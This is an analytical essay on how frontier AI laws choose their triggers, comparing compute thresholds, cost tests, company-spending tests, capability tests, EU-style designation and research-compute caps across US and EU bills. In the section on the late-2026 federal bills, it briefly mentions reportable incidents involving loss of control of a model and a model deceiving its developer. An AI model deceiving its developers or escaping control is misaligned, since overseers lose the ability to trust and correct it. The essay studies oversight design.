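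The department rewrote the rule in October 2023, dropping the condition about data exchange and adding a limit on performance per unit of chip area. This took only a year because officials didn't need Congress. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 had plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running finished models, but the measure barely reflected this ability. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025.

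The A800 exposed a weakness in any rule that joins its conditions with "and". A company can avoid such a rule by failing just one condition, and it will choose the one that is easiest to fail. Several AI bills have the same structure.

### Lower thresholds and moving ones

A legislature can respond to better algorithms by choosing a lower threshold, as Anthropic did when it proposed 10^25 FLOP for federal law. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, dividing the threshold by ten offsets one year of algorithmic progress. Over Epoch AI's full range of estimates, it offsets between seven months and a little over three years.

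A lower threshold also covers many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay almost constant. That makes about 60 models over the four years, which is within the range for a fixed threshold of 10^26. The relative threshold helps most in later years, when fixed thresholds would cover far more models.

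One US rule included a relative test. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

A relative threshold rises with the largest training run, whether or not smaller models have become less dangerous. If the largest run grows from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can fall below the threshold, although it can help an attacker as much as before. One wasteful run could exempt every other developer's models in this way. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret.

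### Compute and cost together

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to the text in ETO AGORA, developers would have estimated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

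The price condition was meant to protect small companies, but it would have weakened the law as chips improved. By the earlier estimate, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million on H100 chips at 16-bit precision. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same number of operations would cost less than $100 million after one year. After four years, $100 million would pay for almost 3 × 10^26 operations. The amount of compute needed to trigger the law would rise, while the amount needed to build a dangerous model fell. The bill's yearly adjustment of the price condition for inflation would have raised the compute needed to trigger the law further.

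A developer could also have escaped the duties by using lower numerical precision. At 8 bits, the same 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, because the chips run twice as fast. Casper and colleagues propose letting either compute or cost trigger the duties, which prevents this but covers more companies.

### Triggers on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to companies instead of models, and could identify those companies by, for example, their yearly spending on AI research. A company that spends billions on research is a likely source of dangerous models however it designs them, and many risks come from what it does internally. Ball has also drafted a statute that defines "frontier AI research and development" by its purpose, which is to develop or train advanced models on extensive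 and diverse data.

Congress moved towards this approach in June 2026, when House members published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft defined large frontier developers by annual revenue above $500 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an ordinary "frontier developer" also needed more than $50 million in revenue under the draft, whereas the state laws have no such minimum.

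In July the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) added research spending. Its definitions look at a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

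Very large developers would also need reviews by independent, government-licensed organisations. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, argued in a statement that linking the requirements to research investment would let smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape. The definition of spending includes security and evaluation, so a company that spends more on safety reaches each category slightly sooner.

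Both categories require revenue as well as spending, so the investor-funded laboratory without sales that escapes SB 53's heavier duties would belong to neither. Both also require the company to have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company could therefore spend $20 billion a year on AI and stay outside the bill if it kept every model below that figure. Anthropic's framework requires a company to meet only one of its two financial conditions, which would cover the laboratory without sales, but it still depends on a compute threshold.

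A trigger based only on spending would solve this, but would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from a large one for a few million dollars.

### Triggers on tested capability

A law can also name the dangerous abilities themselves. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from June 2026, lists abilities that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure. It also lists evidence that a model can substantially speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". Read literally, that phrase excludes a model that automates research only when asked.

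This wording describes what the law is meant to cover more closely than any number does, and changes in model design don't affect it. But someone has to decide what "materially" means and how to test for it. One evaluator might give a model 2.5 million tokens per task and find nothing alarming, while another gives it 50 million and finds that it can break into a company's network. The developer also can't know before training whether the model will meet the trigger. And if duties begin only when there is evidence of a dangerous ability, a company that tests less is less likely to trigger them. A capability trigger therefore has to require the tests and set a minimum budget for them.

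The first version of SB 1047 tried to connect the two approaches. It covered models trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have written effective compute into law and so accounted for improvements in algorithms, but developers and officials would have had to agree on how a hypothetical 2024 model would perform.

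The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a Senate bill, listed dangerous subjects but kept the compute threshold. It would have covered models above 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking. The model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States", which would have excluded one that a company used only internally.

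### Presumption and designation

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". This presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to argue that its model is safe. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it has to find evidence of danger first.

A power to designate has no effect until somebody uses it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let a council of regulators designate financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated four in 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2018 no designations remained, because a court had overturned one and the council had withdrawn the others. GE Capital had sold most of its business by then, but the other three companies were still very large.

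AI regulators will face similar pressure with less time to collect evidence. The AI Act helps a little by letting a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so the first warning doesn't have to come from the Commission's own staff.

### Who can change the number

Most AI laws and bills acknowledge that their compute threshold will need revision, but they differ in who can revise it. The slowest method is in a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require government testing of models above a compute threshold. A new threshold would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

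| Law or bill | Who can change the compute figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Up or down |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | Up or down |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Up or down |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Congress, after recommendations at least every two years | Up or down |
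| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Congress, by joint resolution | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An official in the Commerce Department | Up only |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is close to the quick method that officials used for MTOPS, but it is seriously flawed because it only allows the official to raise the threshold. The official has to choose a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, and has to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances let smaller models become dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

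The review would take place at least every two years, and a new threshold couldn't take effect until 180 days after publication. Even if the official could lower the threshold, about two and a half years could pass before a replacement took effect. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a developer could by then match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if it improved threefold each year.

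The default when officials do nothing also matters. Under SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in force until the agency set a new one. A statute could reverse this by making the threshold fall automatically, say by a factor of three each year, unless the regulator published reasons to stop it. A threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 4 × 10^24 after three years. By then it would cover many harmless models, so companies would press the regulator to review it, whereas nobody with much money has a reason to ask for a fixed threshold to be lowered.

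### Limits on research compute

A different approach restricts how much of its computing power a company can use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could prove that it complies:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with the user, the chip type and the time.
2. It classifies each job by whether the work improves capabilities.
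3. It publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as harmless.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one illustration, a company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research without a limit and 20 percent with one. The limit would apply whether the company trained dense or sparse models, released them or kept them in-house, and improved them through pretraining or reinforcement learning.

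The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit they can't define it precisely. A company could label an experiment as safety work or run it on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't secure enough to verify a slowdown, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

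A limit on the share of chips used for capabilities research also allows the number used to grow as the company adds chips. A company with a million chips and a 20 percent limit can use 200,000 for this research. If it triples its chips, it can use 600,000.

California may be the first to try this. On 7 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of compute that the largest laboratories devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, far more often than any of the compute thresholds are adjusted. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package lawmakers announced that day also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving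 AI.

The bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. This is a relative trigger like Kumar and Manning's, so it keeps the workload constant but would leave out a sixth laboratory that was just as dangerous.

### The federal bills of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three competing bills to regulate frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without its original lead sponsor, Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft.

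*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers that the bills would create but gives no compute, revenue or capability threshold for any of them. The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The SAFE AI announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" without a number. Jacobs promised that the bill would adapt to new technology, and Beyer invited comments on its text, so SAFE AI's definition may still change.

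The bills also differ in when their main duties begin. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would have government evaluators test models before "internal or external deployment", so it would also cover a model that never went on sale. As Hashim and colleagues point out, SAFE AI could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, which is close to Dean and Larsen's idea.

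Most of SAFE AI's measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress wrote a fixed compute threshold into the bill, tenfold yearly gains in efficiency would cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of about 30 before most duties applied.

Some duties start with an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of FRONTIER, notes that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer. The June draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum it left out deception. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control under the July definition. But OpenAI would have had no duty to report it if both models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

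### The designs on five cases

Five hypothetical models make the designs easier to compare. In this example, the largest training run so far took 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the law targets the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack.

- Dense: a large company trained this model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and outdated methods, then released it. It is too weak to be dangerous.
- Sparse: another large company released this mixture-of-experts model, which took a tenth as much compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It is dangerous.
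- Distilled: a start-up used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train this small model on another company's outputs, and published its parameters. It is dangerous.
- Long-running: a small company trained this modest model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It is dangerous only if a user gives it 1,000 times the usual inference budget.
- Internal: a large company trained this model with 10^27 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. It is dangerous.

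| Design | Dense | Sparse | Distilled | Long-running | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Wrongly includes | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Lower threshold of 10^25 | Wrongly includes | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| A tenth of the largest run | Rightly leaves out | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Compute and cost, as in SB 1047 | Wrongly includes | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
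| Company's revenue or research spending | Wrongly includes | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Tested capability | Rightly leaves out | Catches | Catches if someone tests it | Catches if the test budget is large | Catches if tests precede internal use |
| EU presumption with designation | Wrongly includes until the company rebuts it | Catches | Catches if designated | Catches if designated | Misses until release |
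| 10^26, which a regulator can only raise | Wrongly includes unless raised enough | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Limit on research compute | Wrongly includes | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |

The threshold of 10^26 covers the dense model, which should be exempt, and misses the sparse one. Lowering it to 10^25 covers the sparse model too, and a capability test can later exempt the dense one. Company-based triggers and limits on research compute don't distinguish between a company's models, so they include harmless work at any company large enough to qualify.

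Seven of the nine designs miss both the distilled model and the long-running model. A compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP would catch both, but a run of that size costs about $1.4 million at the prices given earlier, so the law would apply to many universities and small firms. Counting the teacher model's compute would catch the distilled model only if the rule included teacher models owned by other companies. The danger from the long-running model comes from the user's budget, which the developer may never know.

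Duties that begin with training or depend on company size easily cover a model used only inside the company. The EU's duties begin too late for such a model because they depend on the company placing it on the market. MONITOR would leave the same gap by requiring approval only before release. SAFE AI would close it by requiring tests before internal deployment.

### Predictability and discretion

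Developers, investors and courts can apply a fixed number without asking an official. A developer can calculate before training whether its model will be covered, and a regulator can't use the number to punish a critic or spare a friend. A regulator with discretion can respond to a distilled model that nobody foresaw, but companies will lobby the regulator, and it may decide acting is too much trouble.

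In American bank regulation, companies persuaded Congress to raise a fixed threshold, and the regulator then made too little use of its discretion. A 2010 law applied stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also criticised the lighter rules and hesitant supervision that followed the 2018 law.

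The right trigger for a duty depends on how much the duty costs the company. If a company that crosses a threshold only has to notify the regulator, including one by mistake does little damage, and a low fixed number is reasonable. An order to stop a release can cost a company billions, so it should depend on evidence about the particular model, and the company should be able to appeal. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. Starting early with duties that cost little, such as notification, can produce the evidence needed for more costly ones.

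### Compute first, tests afterwards

Like Heim and Koessler, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way to update the threshold. Estimating compute before training leaves time to secure the model's parameters and prepare capability tests, which can then clear a model like the dense model.

A compute threshold can also cover models with abilities that tests miss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that models trained at a greater scale may have new abilities that evaluators fail to detect. A regulator still has some reason to require security and incident reports for a very large model that passes every test, because evaluators can test only for abilities they have thought of.

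A statute could combine the two steps in this way, with illustrative numbers:

1. Notice: A developer notifies the regulator before it trains a model expected to exceed 10^25 operations, under a published counting rule.
2. Testing: Independent evaluators test the model for listed abilities before the developer releases it or uses it for internal research. They can spend up to $10,000 per task, make repeated attempts and use the best available harness.
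3. Duties: The test results determine the safety measures. A model that passes keeps only basic duties on security and incident reporting.
4. Smaller models: The regulator tests the highest-scoring models below the threshold every quarter. It can designate any that match a covered model's dangerous abilities, with published reasons and a right of appeal.
5. Revision: The threshold falls threefold each year unless the regulator publishes reasons for a different number. The regulator can also change the unit or the counting rule.

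The dense model would go through one round of tests and remain subject only to the basic duties. If the developers gave honest notice, evaluators would test the sparse and internal models before those models could do much harm. Evaluators would probably discover the long-running model in a quarterly review, because they can spend much more than an ordinary user.

The distilled model remains a problem because its developer published the parameters, so people could keep running copies after a designation. Designating it earlier would require testing every small model before release, which is the burden the compute filter was supposed to avoid. The law could instead require the teacher model's developer, which is large enough to be covered, to watch for customers who collect the model's outputs in bulk. That would make distillation slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't work if the teacher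 was an open-weight model.
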